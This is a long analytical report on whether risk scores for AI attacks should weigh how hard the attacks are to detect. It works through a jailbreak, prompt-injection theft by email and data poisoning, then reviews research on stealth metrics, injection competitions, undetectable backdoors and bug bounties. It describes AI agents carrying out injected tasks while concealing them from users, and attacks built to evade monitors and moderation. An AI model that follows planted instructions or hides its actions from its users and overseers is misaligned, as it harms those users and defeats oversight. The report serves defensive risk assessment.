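Detection ratings also go out of date faster for attacks than for faulty parts. A test rig that catches weak brackets this year will probably catch them next year. But an attacker who can get a copy of the company's email filter can keep rewording hidden instructions until they pass. The company may still rate the filter by how well it did against last year's wording.

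FMEA can also miss attacks in which every component works as intended. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) warns that the method considers single faults and may not identify hazards that involve several components. In Attack B, the assistant is supposed to read incoming email, open files and send messages. The danger comes from combining these functions, so a team that examined each one separately might never list or rate the theft.

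Van Vroonhoven notes that device makers can usually leave sabotage out of risk management because they can't reasonably foresee it, but that they can sometimes foresee hacking. Even when hacking is foreseeable, its probability is less stable than that of a mechanical fault. Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that scores that multiply these factors can misdirect spending on protection against terrorism. The same concern applies to a detection term in a score for AI attacks, because attackers can respond to whatever the defender does with the score.

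### Seven designs applied to the three attacks

Suppose a team rates the three attacks from 1 to 5, where a high number for difficulty of detection means the attack is hard to notice.

| | A: public jailbreak | B: theft by email | C: data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Impact | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Difficulty of detection | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Under the invented dollar figures for these attacks, B has the largest expected loss, and A and C have equal expected losses. The next table shows how seven designs would rank the attacks.

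| Design | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection term | 10 | 12 | 10 | B, then A and C |
| One of eight likelihood factors | 9.3 | 11.6 | 11.9 | C, B, A |
| Full multiplier | 20 | 36 | 50 | C, B, A |
| Tie-breaker | 10 | 12 | 10 | B, C, A |
| Lookup table (Action Priority) | Medium | High | High | B and C, then A |
| Separate label | 10, harm is instant | 12, about 30 days | 10, about 200 days | B, then A and C |
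| Decision tree | Scheduled | Immediate | Out-of-cycle | B, C, A |

**Leaving out detection** and multiplying only likelihood by impact gives the same order as the expected losses. This works here because C's impact rating of 5 already assumes that the poisoning goes unnoticed for 200 days. The score is simple and avoids double counting, but it hides that assumption. If the company found a way to notice the poisoning on the first day, C's impact might fall to 2 and its score to 4, but only if someone remembered to regrade the impact. This design suits teams that review their impact ratings whenever their monitoring changes, and publishers of general scores such as CVSS.

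The second row makes difficulty of detection one of eight factors that are averaged to give likelihood, with the other seven set to the original likelihood rating. C's likelihood rises from 2 to 2.375, and multiplying by its impact of 5 gives 11.9, just enough to overtake B even though detection is only an eighth of the likelihood score. A lead of a quarter of a point means very little on ordinal scales, so OWASP's advice for AIVSS, to ignore differences within a severity band, would be sensible here too. This design keeps the influence of detection small, but it treats slow detection as if it made attacks more frequent. It suits a company whose monitoring mostly stops attacks before they do harm.

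Using difficulty of detection as a full multiplier puts C well ahead of B, which is clearly wrong given their expected losses. In this example, difficulty of detection has the same value as impact for every attack, so the formula amounts to likelihood × impact² and counts C's long delay twice.

The same formula works much better if the team rates impact as if someone would notice each attack within a day. A and C would then each cost $5,000 per harmful attack, and B would cost $11,000. With impact ratings of 2 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, the scores would be 20, 36 and 20, in the same order as the expected losses. The exact match is partly luck, but leaving the delay out of impact removes the main error. A multiplier also lowers the score when monitoring improves. It suits teams that can get every analyst to use the one-day assumption, but it still tends to overrate attacks whose harm is instant.

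**A tie-breaker** ranks attacks by likelihood × impact and uses detection only when two scores are equal. B stays first and C moves ahead of A. Double counting is nearly harmless here, since detection can't move an attack above one with a higher score. The impact grade has to include the harm done before the team notices the attack, whereas the multiplier needs impact graded as though the team would notice everything within a day. Graded that way, C would score 2 × 2 = 4 and come last, and the tie-breaker couldn't change that. A tie-breaker suits a team that has a long list with many equal scores, or one that sorts attacks into bands and wants an order within each band.

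**A lookup table.** To use Barsalou's grid, the team has to convert its ratings to the 1 to 10 scale. Doubling them gives A a medium priority and B and C a high one. The result protects against severe harm, and people can dispute individual cells without changing a whole formula. But it no longer distinguishes B from C, and the priorities depend on how the team converts its ratings. Doubling C's likelihood gives an occurrence of 4, so C would stay high even if its difficulty of detection fell to the minimum. If the team had converted that likelihood to 3, the same improvement would have moved C from high to low.

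A company could avoid the conversion by writing its own 125-cell table for the 1 to 5 scales. This is a lot of work for a small team but reasonable for a large company that needs dozens of teams or suppliers to reach the same answer from the same ratings.

The team can keep the plain score and report the expected time to detection beside it as a separate label. A and C both score 10, but the labels show that faster detection would help little with one and a great deal with the other. The European Medicines Agency's guideline likewise lists detectability separately from probability and severity among the things people may need to communicate about a risk.

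A label preserves the most information because it doesn't combine days and ratings into one number. But people sort spreadsheets by the score and may never look at the label. A label also leaves each reader to decide how much 200 days should matter. It suits a team that chooses its monitoring and its repairs in separate discussions, as long as the people who control the monitoring budget see the label.

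Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which SEI developed for software flaws, replaces the score with a decision tree, a series of questions that lead to an action. In the version for organisations that install security fixes, the questions cover whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much harm it could do. The possible actions are to defer the fix, schedule it, install it out-of-cycle (sooner than the normal timetable) or install it immediately. None of the questions is about detection, but a team could add some.

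The last row of the table comes from a simple adapted tree. The first question is whether the harm grows while nobody notices. For A it doesn't, so the team ignores detection and schedules a fix based on likelihood and impact. For B and C it does, so the next question is whether the company would notice within a week. It wouldn't in either case. The last question is whether attackers already use the technique against systems like this one. If they use B's but not yet C's, B needs immediate action and C gets an out-of-cycle check of the model and its training data.

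A tree can therefore count detection for some attacks and leave it out for others, which a single weight can't do. It suits teams that need to choose an action more than they need a ranked list. The main distortion occurs at the cut-offs. With a one-week cut-off, a theft the company would notice on day six gets a different answer from one it would notice on day eight. Each new question also adds branches, and people may disagree about the answers as much as they did about the ratings. For B, the company would need evidence, such as the result of a planted test email, to say whether it would notice a theft within a week.

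## Whether stealthy attacks deserve a higher score

The seven designs differ most on Attack C, the data poisoning. Some rank it equal to the public jailbreak, while others rank it above every other attack. Choosing between them depends partly on whether an attack should score higher just because it is hard to notice.

A theft that goes on for longer usually costs more, but it is less clear whether a team that has already graded likelihood and impact should add anything for stealth. Supporters can argue that unnoticed attacks last and recur, that skilled attackers favour quiet methods, and that the records used to estimate likelihood leave out attacks nobody noticed. Opponents can reply that many attackers don't bother to hide, that hiding makes an attack weaker or slower, and that detectability ratings are often out of date or were guesses to begin with.

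### For: unnoticed attacks last longer and can be repeated

If a company has the same chance of noticing an attack each day, the attack lasts an average of 20 days when that chance is 5% and 100 days when it is 1%. Long attacks are easier against AI systems with a memory. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a maker of security-testing software, points out that an instruction planted in an assistant's permanent memory affects every later session that reads from it, so the attacker has to get through only once.

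A technique that nobody has noticed also stays usable. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages, and a small number of templates accounted for most of them. Someone with a working template can paste it into page after page until defenders learn to filter it out. But heavy reuse also helps defenders, because a filter that recognises one copy will probably catch the rest.

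One objection to scoring stealthy attacks higher is that it counts duration twice, since duration belongs in the impact grade. For a team that writes down how long it expects an attack to last, that would be reason enough not to raise the score, except that attackers can also repeat an attack that goes undetected.

But most teams don't write it down, and an analyst who pictures a typical theft probably pictures one that somebody discovered. Repetition changes the number of attacks, not the harm from each. Teams that estimate how many outsiders might try an attack rarely ask how often a successful attacker could come back. In both cases, it is best to correct the wrong grade, but adding a detection term is better than leaving the error in place.

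### For: skilled attackers prefer methods that won't get them caught

For the Lancaster University doctoral thesis *Anticipating Adversary Cost*, Derbyshire (2022) asked six senior security testers to break into two linked computers and explain what each step would cost a real attacker. They started with a scan that revealed a well-known flaw in the first computer. Once inside, they found a saved password and used it to reach the second.

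The exercise had no monitoring, but the possibility of it shaped the testers' decisions throughout. They would slow down their scans, and they would write their own attack code because monitoring software recognises the popular toolkits. One described how they would attack a customer whose server had users in Australia, by renting a machine there and working during the Australian day so that the traffic looked normal. All six cared more about the risk of detection or failure than about time or money, and would spend as much of both as they could to reduce that risk.

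Six people is a small sample, although Derbyshire found that the answers had begun to repeat by the second interview. A bigger problem is that all six imitate advanced attackers for a living, and a criminal in a country that won't prosecute may care much less about getting caught. Derbyshire also reviewed reports of past attacks, which supported time and money as factors but weren't enough to infer with confidence that the attackers had weighed risk. The evidence for risk, the most important factor, therefore comes from the interviews alone. That evidence also combines detection with failure, so it doesn't show how much of the concern is about getting caught and how much is about the attack not working.

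The scale for attackers' intent in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, summarized below, includes attackers who don't care whether they are detected.

| Intent | What the attacker wants | Concern about detection |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | To disrupt, deface or misuse systems | None |
| Low | To get sensitive information, or to disrupt or misuse systems | None |
| Moderate | To get or change specific information, or cause disruption, from a foothold in the systems | Some, particularly in long attacks |
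| High | To undermine critical functions by keeping a presence in the systems | A great deal, particularly while preparing future attacks |
| Very high | To cripple or destroy a core function | Only if disclosure would get in the way |

On NIST's intent scale, attackers' concern about detection rises with intent, then falls at the highest level. A spy who wants to read a company's email for years has to stay hidden, while a saboteur ready to destroy the system may need to hide only until the last moment. NIST grades capability separately, so a highly skilled attacker could have any level of intent. The premise is more accurate if limited to skilled attackers who want to stay in the system.

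Attackers' preference for quiet methods affects how often they use them, so a careful estimate of likelihood would already include it. But on some scales, such as Nagaraja and Bahsi's, an attack that needs stealth can get a lower grade because it takes more effort. A team using such a scale has good reason to raise the likelihood of quiet attacks when it expects patient, well-funded opponents.

One of Derbyshire's testers also remarked that an attacker who stays longer gives the defender more time to notice. If the defender has a 1% chance of detecting an attack each day, it has a 45% chance of detecting it within 60 days and a 97% chance within a year. Even an attack that is very hard to notice on any given day is therefore unlikely to stay hidden for several years.

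### For: incident records miss the attacks nobody noticed

Teams often estimate an attack's likelihood from records of past incidents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident is counted only if someone recognises the harm as an AI failure, a record survives, and the record reaches someone who reports it. A shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media is likely to be counted, while slow, subtle harm is among the least likely to be.

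The effects of the filters multiply. Suppose people recognise 90% of harmful jailbreaks, record 80% of those and report half of the recorded ones, so the database contains 36% of the jailbreaks. If the corresponding rates for data poisoning are 5%, 50% and 20%, the database contains 0.5% of the poisonings. With 200 attacks of each kind, it would list 72 jailbreaks and one poisoning.

Those figures are invented, but researchers who work with incident data agree that under-reporting is serious. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, describes two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Its researchers suspect that under-reporting is by far the stronger bias.

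Stealth is only one reason attacks go unrecorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclosed about their risks, notes that incident databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Even an obvious attack on a small firm in Vietnam might therefore be missing from them. Scoring stealthy attacks higher would not correct this bias.

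OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications is a useful test because it combines incident data with expert opinion. OWASP (2026) announced that it had tested its community's expertise against thousands of real incidents, but didn't give the weights. Two security companies that reported on the list, ReversingLabs and Invicti, both put the practitioners' vote at three quarters of the total and the incident data at one quarter. OWASP gathered 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders set the weight of the data low enough that one noisy year couldn't override the vote, but high enough to move an entry when opinion and evidence differed widely.

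The data's weight, a quarter of the total, is enough for under-reporting to matter. If the vote and the data were both marked out of 10, an undercount that cut a risk's data mark from 8 to 2 would lower its total by 1.5 points.

A low incident count for prompt injection can't establish by itself that defences are working. The count is low if defenders block most attempts, but it is just as low if thefts go unnoticed, and the danger is then much greater. OWASP nevertheless credits defenders rather than stealth for the low count, and Invicti concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

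A company with few recorded attacks on its email assistant could find out whether its defences are working or attacks are going unnoticed by sending the assistant 100 harmless test messages with hidden instructions. If the assistant ignored 95 of them, the defences would explain the low count. If it obeyed 60 and staff reported only two, the company's records would be missing nearly all successful attacks.

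Expert votes don't fully solve the problem, because experts too learn mostly from attacks that somebody noticed. They can also overlook visible failures. Practitioners ranked misinformation (false or misleading output that people or other systems rely on) near the bottom in the OWASP vote, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list.

A company can correct for under-reporting by dividing the number of attacks it recorded by the share it would notice. If it recorded three thefts last year and tests suggest that it notices 30% of them, the best estimate is ten. A team that makes this correction shouldn't also raise the score through a detection term, because that would count under-reporting twice.

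Dividing recorded thefts by the detection rate doesn't help when none were recorded, because the result is still zero. An upper limit on the true rate is more informative. If thefts occur independently, a company that would notice 90% of them and recorded none last year can be 95% confident that the true average is below about 3.3 a year. For a company that would notice only 10%, the limit is about 30. The same clean record is much weaker evidence that thefts are rare at the second company, which is probably the best argument for considering detectability when estimating likelihood.

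### Against: many attackers have no need to hide

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Many researchers were then working on defences against barely visible changes to images. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the altered image would have to be indistinguishable from the original, but they found no compelling example.

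"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" gives examples of real attackers who don't need to be subtle. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to fool copyright-detection software, but the viewers want to see the match and will put up with odd cropping. A spammer can build an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an existing one. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could knock it over instead of spending days designing subtle stickers.

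More recent work on network security supports the same conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) discusses attacks that use a model's internal workings to find small changes that will fool an intrusion detector. Outsiders rarely have access to those workings. The paper cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever evaded detection this way. They considered simple changes made without any knowledge of the model more practical.

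The lack of evidence offers limited reassurance, because an attacker who fooled an intrusion detector would leave no alert. Incident records are unreliable for the same reason. The argument about access is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attacks.

Attackers do hide when hiding takes little effort. About 70% of the web instructions that Khodayari and Acharya found were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, and many of the rest used formatting tricks to keep visitors from seeing them. Some of the 70% may be there only because machines read those parts, and not everyone who writes such instructions is an attacker. Still, these instructions are often hidden from people.

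Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can give the attacker better deniability and be used for longer. They argue that attackers rarely need perfect concealment, which is a good reason not to give an attack extra points just because people can't see it. But that argument doesn't justify ignoring how long a theft would go on.

### Against: hiding can make an attack weaker, slower or smaller

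Hiding an attack often makes it less reliable, harder to carry out or slower. *Hide and Seek* (2022), a study of whether attacks on image-recognition models are as stealthy as researchers assume, found that changes weak enough to escape notice were unlikely to fool a model reliably. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues note that subtly altering a stop sign takes expertise and may fail on a real car, while knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle. Derbyshire's testers would accept slower scans to avoid detection, which means scanning fewer targets in the same time.

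If stealth makes an attack less likely to succeed, a scoring team should include that reduction in likelihood. Suppose Attack B has two versions, each with the usual 20 attempts a year and a loss of $10,000 per theft plus $1,000 per unnoticed day. The crude version succeeds 20% of the time and the company notices it after a day. The careful version succeeds 5% of the time and goes unnoticed for 30 days. The expected loss is $44,000 a year for the crude version and $40,000 for the careful one.

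The careful version is much harder to notice but does slightly less damage overall. It would do more damage than the other version if its success rate were above 5.5%. A team that gave both versions the same likelihood and then added points for stealth would be ignoring the careful version's lower success rate.

Hiding an instruction in white text on a white background, however, takes almost no effort and may not make it any less effective. Pete Pickerill, a software executive whom ReversingLabs quotes, notes that attackers can now conceal instructions in images, audio and documents. The argument that stealth makes attacks harder or less effective is therefore fairly strong for subtle changes to images and weak for text that only a machine will read. Patient attackers may also accept these drawbacks, as Derbyshire's testers did.

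### Against: the rating may be out of date, or a guess

A detectability rating describes a particular defender's monitoring, which can change. If a company starts holding outgoing files for approval, an earlier rating of "very hard to notice" is no longer correct. Attacks can also become harder to notice when an experienced analyst leaves or the company starts keeping logs for less time. Attackers also change their plans in response to safeguards they perceive, which NIST calls "threat shifting."

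Detectability ratings go out of date, but so does every other rating, including an impact grade that assumes an attack will go unnoticed for 200 days. Detectability has the added problem that a broken monitor stops sending alerts, which looks the same as a week without attacks.

NIST advises organisations to identify the risk factors that need continuing attention and lets them reassess only the factors that have changed. A team could follow this advice by dating each detectability rating, naming the monitor it depends on, and repeating a planted test whenever that monitor changes. A team that can't do this should give the rating very little weight.

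Often the team has no evidence about how hard an attack is to detect. A cautious assessor may then enter the maximum rating, and an attack that nobody has studied will rank above one that the team understands. Suppose two attacks each have a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 3, and the team multiplies these by difficulty of detection. One attack has a tested difficulty of 3 and scores 27. The other has an unknown difficulty, so it gets a 5 and scores 45. If every rating from 1 to 5 were equally plausible for the second attack, its average score would also be 27.

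The cautious assessor is partly right. A company that has never tested whether it would notice an attack has probably not built anything to notice it, so a rating of 4 might be a fair guess. But the company may also not know because the attack is new or rare, or because nobody has checked a researcher's claim of stealth against ordinary monitoring. A score of "27, possible range 9 to 45" would reflect this uncertainty better than 45. It would also show that the next step is a test, which may be much cheaper than a new defence.

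### Four hard cases

When a jailbreak gets a model to give out dangerous instructions, the harm is immediate and late detection can't undo it. Stealth therefore doesn't justify a higher score by making a single attack last longer, but it may justify one by letting people repeat the attack. If one person a day uses the jailbreak and the company can block it after noticing, noticing on day 10 instead of day 100 prevents 90 harmful answers. If a single answer is enough for a catastrophe, detection helps only if it happens before the model replies.

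Extortionists often announce themselves, as in many of Mandiant's ransomware cases, but only once they can make a threat. A company might have a nearly 100% chance of noticing the attack within a month, because the criminals leave a ransom note, but only a 10% chance of noticing it before they lock its files.

A team that used the monthly figure would lower the score of an attack it was unlikely to stop. Kutscher reports that criminal groups now try to prevent recovery, so the damage may be large even when an attack is announced early. Detection should lower the score only if it comes before the harm is hard to reverse, whoever reveals the attack.

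**A visible attack that can't be stopped.** An attacker can flood an AI service with requests that cost almost nothing to send but a lot to process. A spending cap would normally limit the damage, but a crisis helpline might not be able to use one, because it can't turn people away and can't tell false requests from real ones. If the flood costs the helpline $2,000 a day and lasts 20 days, until the attacker loses interest, the loss is $40,000, the same as one theft in the original Attack B.

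The helpline's staff can see the bill rising from the first hour, so the flood is rated 1 for difficulty of detection, compared with 3 for Attack B. If the two attacks had the same likelihood and impact, using that rating as a full multiplier would give the flood a third of Attack B's score. That is plainly wrong, because noticing the flood did nothing to reduce the harm. A detection rating should lower a score only if the defender can do something useful with the warning.

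In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a fault that no efficient test of the model will reveal. This proof would support giving such a fault the maximum rating for difficulty of detection, at least for tests of the model itself. A company using the model might still notice the fault's effects, for example if an audit of past decisions turned up unexplained losses.

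Suppose Attack C planted such a fault and nobody found it before the company replaced the model 800 days later. At $5,000 a day, the loss would be $4 million. If the attack succeeded once every twenty years, the expected loss would be $200,000 a year, more than Attack B's $160,000. Attack C would rank first without extra points for stealth, because the calculation already includes the fault's full duration. But planting the fault requires control over training, and if attackers managed that less than once in 25 years, Attack B would rank first again.

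### When each argument holds

Stealth justifies a higher score if the loss grows or the attacker can strike again while nobody notices, if the defender could limit the damage after noticing, and if the existing grades don't already account for this. A team that grades impact as if every attack ends within a day, and bases likelihood on raw incident counts, has left stealth out of both grades. If the team has already recorded "200 days unnoticed" beside the impact grade and corrected its counts for missed attacks, raising the score further would count stealth twice.

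Attackers' preference for quiet methods matters most to organisations where continued access is valuable to an attacker, such as access to a law firm's email or to a model that makes lending decisions every day. It matters much less to a company whose likely attackers want to make its chatbot say something embarrassing and post the result online.

The case against scoring stealthy attacks higher is strongest when a crude attack would serve the attacker just as well, or when hiding the attack reduces its chance of success more than it prolongs the harm. The case is weak when hiding has almost no drawback for the attacker, as with hidden text in an email. A particular detectability rating may be unreliable because it is outdated or a guess, but regular tests can fix both problems. If nobody knows which monitor a rating refers to or when that monitor was last tested, the team should leave the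 rating out of the score and record detectability as unknown.

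## How stealth is measured and rewarded in AI security research

A team gets the best evidence of how detectable an attack is by testing its own monitors, but a team that faces a new kind of attack usually has to start with published research. Researchers measure stealth in several ways, and each measure supports a different conclusion.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
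| Similarity to normal inputs | The most that any detector watching those inputs could achieve | Monitors that watch something else |
| Hit rate of a named detector at a stated false alarm rate | How often one particular monitor catches the attack | Other monitors, and attackers who adapt to this one |
| Whether people notice | Whether a human monitor would help | People with more training, more time or more reason for suspicion |
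| Whether an AI agent tells its user | Whether the user gets a warning | Whether the user reads the warning and acts on it |
| Attempts flagged before one succeeds | How many early warnings the defender gets | Anything that happens after the attack succeeds |

### Illusory attacks and a formal limit on detectability

An older study covers the first three measures. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied software agents that had learned simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The attacker falsifies what the agent sees and tries to do as much harm as possible within a limit, ε:

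KL(normal observations ‖ observations under attack) ≤ ε

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If it is zero, the distributions are identical, and even the best possible detector can only guess.

For larger divergences, a standard bound that Franzmeyer and colleagues cite limits the share of attacks a detector can catch. If the divergence over one run of the task is 0.1, no detector with a 3% false alarm rate can catch more than about 17% of attacks. If the detector can judge ten independent runs together, the divergence adds up to 1 and the ceiling rises to about 69%, so even this abstract measure needs a time limit.

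Staying undetectable makes the attack slightly weaker. In the study's simplest example, the agent earns 1 on average without an attack, 0 under an ordinary attack, and 1/6 under an attack with zero divergence. The undetectable attack therefore does five sixths as much damage as the ordinary one. But a company can't calculate the divergence for something like its incoming email, because it would have to know how probable every possible message is.

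For a more practical test, the researchers trained a detector on normal runs of four simulated tasks and set its false alarm rate to 3%. It caught two existing kinds of attack almost every time but rarely caught the illusory attacks. They then set the attacker's score to zero in every run the detector flagged. The existing attacks did more damage than the illusory ones, but this adjustment cut their scores to nearly zero, below those of the illusory attacks.

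The adjustment assumes that detection prevents all the harm, so the result supports counting early detection under likelihood but can't show how much late detection helps. The researchers also tuned ε to the detector's sensitivity on each task, so the low hit rate is a fair estimate for an attacker who has studied the detector and probably too pessimistic for one who hasn't.

In the human test, ten people watched a video of each of two tasks running normally, then judged whether videos from a mix of normal and attacked runs showed the same system. They were good at spotting the existing attacks, but they called the illusory attacks suspicious about as often as the normal runs. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with ten people could easily miss a modest one. An operator who had watched the same machine for years might also do better than a newcomer who had seen a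 few short clips.

### DREAM's Observability score

A more recent measure looks easier to put into a risk score but has much less behind it. Lu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, tested 12 AI models as agents. Another model planned the attacks, which ran for up to five steps across simulated systems such as patient databases. Each agent faced 100 of these chains of attacks. One of the five results for each agent is:

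Observability = 100 − average stealth score of the attacker's successful steps

The Observability scores range from 44.8 for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lu and colleagues don't name a detector, give a false alarm rate or explain how they award points for stealth, so a score of 71.95 doesn't mean a 72% chance of noticing an attack. They also define Observability first as the agent's ability to recognise a threat and later as how "noisy" the successful attacks were, and an agent could do well on one of these and badly on the other.

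Observability also adds very little information beyond the attack success rate. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two is about −0.99, so Observability can be predicted almost exactly from the success rate. One possible reason is that the average covers all 100 chains. If a chain with no successful steps counts as having no stealth, every failed chain raises Observability. A risk score that included both numbers would count nearly the same information twice.

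Small differences between models are even less meaningful. When the researchers tested two of the models three times each, Observability varied by 2.0 points for one and 2.5 for the other. Seven of the 12 models score within four points of each other.

### Whether an AI agent tells its user

In Attack B, the theft by email, the user may see nothing except the assistant's final reply. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, therefore divide successful prompt injections into two groups:

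attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

A successful attack is overt if the final reply reveals the injected task or its effects, and covert if it doesn't. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers found that its labels agreed well with those of human reviewers. They ran 949 combinations of a user's request and an attacker's goal in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office systems.

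The table gives their results for one existing attack, with no defences in place. The last column is the covert rate divided by the success rate.

| Model | Attack success rate | Covert success rate | Share of successes that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 54% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 79% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 83% |

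Much newer models are now available, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The variation between models is more useful. The same attack stays hidden half the time with one model and five sixths of the time with another, so a single published rating for "prompt injection" can't replace a test of the model a company uses.

The two rates can also rank attacks differently. On Llama-3.3-70B, the ChatInject attack succeeded 32.1% of the time, more often than the attack in the table, but its covert rate was only 2.6%. A team concerned about hidden thefts would worry more about the attack in the table.

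An estimate of expected harm can directly include the share of successful attacks that stay hidden. In Attack B, the reply arrives after the first files have been stolen, so a warning in it can shorten the time to detection but can't prevent the immediate loss. Suppose the user acts at once on every warning, and the company otherwise takes 30 days to notice. If half the thefts stay hidden, the average time to detection is 15 days and the yearly loss falls from $160,000 to $100,000. If 83% stay hidden, the loss falls only to about $140,000.

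Real savings would probably be smaller, because Lee and colleagues tested what the agent wrote, not whether anyone read it. A busy user might skim past a line about a forwarded file. On the other hand, they acknowledge that a user might spot a covert attack later in a longer conversation.

On Qwen3-235B, a software detector that screened the material the agent read cut the success rate of the attack in the table from 37.6% to 7.4%, and the covert rate from 29.7% to 4.4%. About 60% of the attacks that still succeeded were hidden from the user. A company would need to know how much harmless material the detector also blocked before crediting it with the whole reduction.

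### Competitions that require concealment

A public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, had already made concealment a condition of success. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI labs and the British and American government AI institutes, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool by planting instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an AI agent would read.

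The competition's organisers used two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and an AI judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. Concealment was always one of the criteria, and an attack had to score above 7 on all of them. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, 7 checked only the action and 2 checked only the reply, so 34 required concealment.

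The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3.2%, succeeded. Success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 16% of attempts on Gemini got the agent to carry out the action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, compared with about 24% for Opus. The concealment rule cut Gemini's measured success rate roughly in half and Opus's by about three quarters.

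The competition tested whether attacks could be hidden from a user who reads only the reply, with no other monitor in place. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues had asked AI suppliers to turn off their usual filters. These percentages therefore aren't estimates of how often a real attack would go unnoticed. They are more useful for comparing models under the same rules, although participants didn't put equal effort into attacking each one.

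In one of its scenarios, hiding the attack is part of the harm. An email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline. If the assistant mentioned the message, the user could still meet the deadline and would lose almost nothing. A team that measured likelihood by the competition's rules would already have counted concealment, so raising the score again for stealth would count it twice.

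*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes an earlier competition that tested whether attacks could evade detection by software. Participants emailed instructions to a simulated assistant. A submission succeeded only if the assistant sent the right content to the right address and, on levels with a detector, the detector missed the attack. An attack could pass this test and still be obvious to a user, or pass the Arena's test and still trigger a company's filter.

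### Flagged attempts as the attacker's main cost

Attackers often need many tries, and each failure can give them away. Research on fooling image filters used to compare attacks by the total number of attempts they needed. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that attempts the filter flags should count for much more, because they can get an account suspended. They propose:

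attacker's cost = all attempts × base cost + flagged attempts × extra cost of a flag

On a standard image model, at least half of the attempts that existing attacks made would have been flagged, and for one attack the share was 84%. To estimate how much worse a flagged attempt is for an attacker than an ordinary one, the researchers looked at social media platforms' rules. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. The researchers concluded that one flagged attempt is roughly as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones.

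Counting only flagged attempts, rather than all attempts, can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, an existing attack needed 225 attempts, 172 of which were flagged. A new version needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. The existing attack ranks better on total attempts, but under a rule like Meta's it would require about 25 accounts, compared with about 12 for the new version.

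The count of flagged attempts would suit Attack A, the public jailbreak, if people were still adjusting it against the live system. With 79 flags, the defender has 79 chances to intervene before the attack works, which could make early detection more likely and deter some attackers. The flags are of little use if nobody acts on them or if new accounts cost almost nothing. The measure is much less suitable for Attack C, the data poisoning, because the attacker may need to tamper with the data only once.

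Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that defenders report how many flagged attempts an attack needs before it works. A company could collect this figure from its own tests if it also recorded what each flag triggered. Their measure doesn't cover monitors that look for suspicious patterns across many attempts, so it may underestimate a well-equipped defender.

### What AI bug bounties pay for

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, vary in how they treat stealth. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions "without prompting moderation". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and kept the condition. A jailbreak must therefore beat the moderation system to win the main prize, but greater stealth earns nothing extra.

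This is a sensible condition for dangerous biological information, because late detection can't undo the harm. It also means the bounty tests the model and its monitor together. But the condition seems to apply only to the winning conversation, so a researcher could trigger moderation many times while preparing the prompt.

In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). OpenAI asks for jailbreaks that defeat a "predefined biosafety challenge", and the announcement doesn't repeat the moderation condition.

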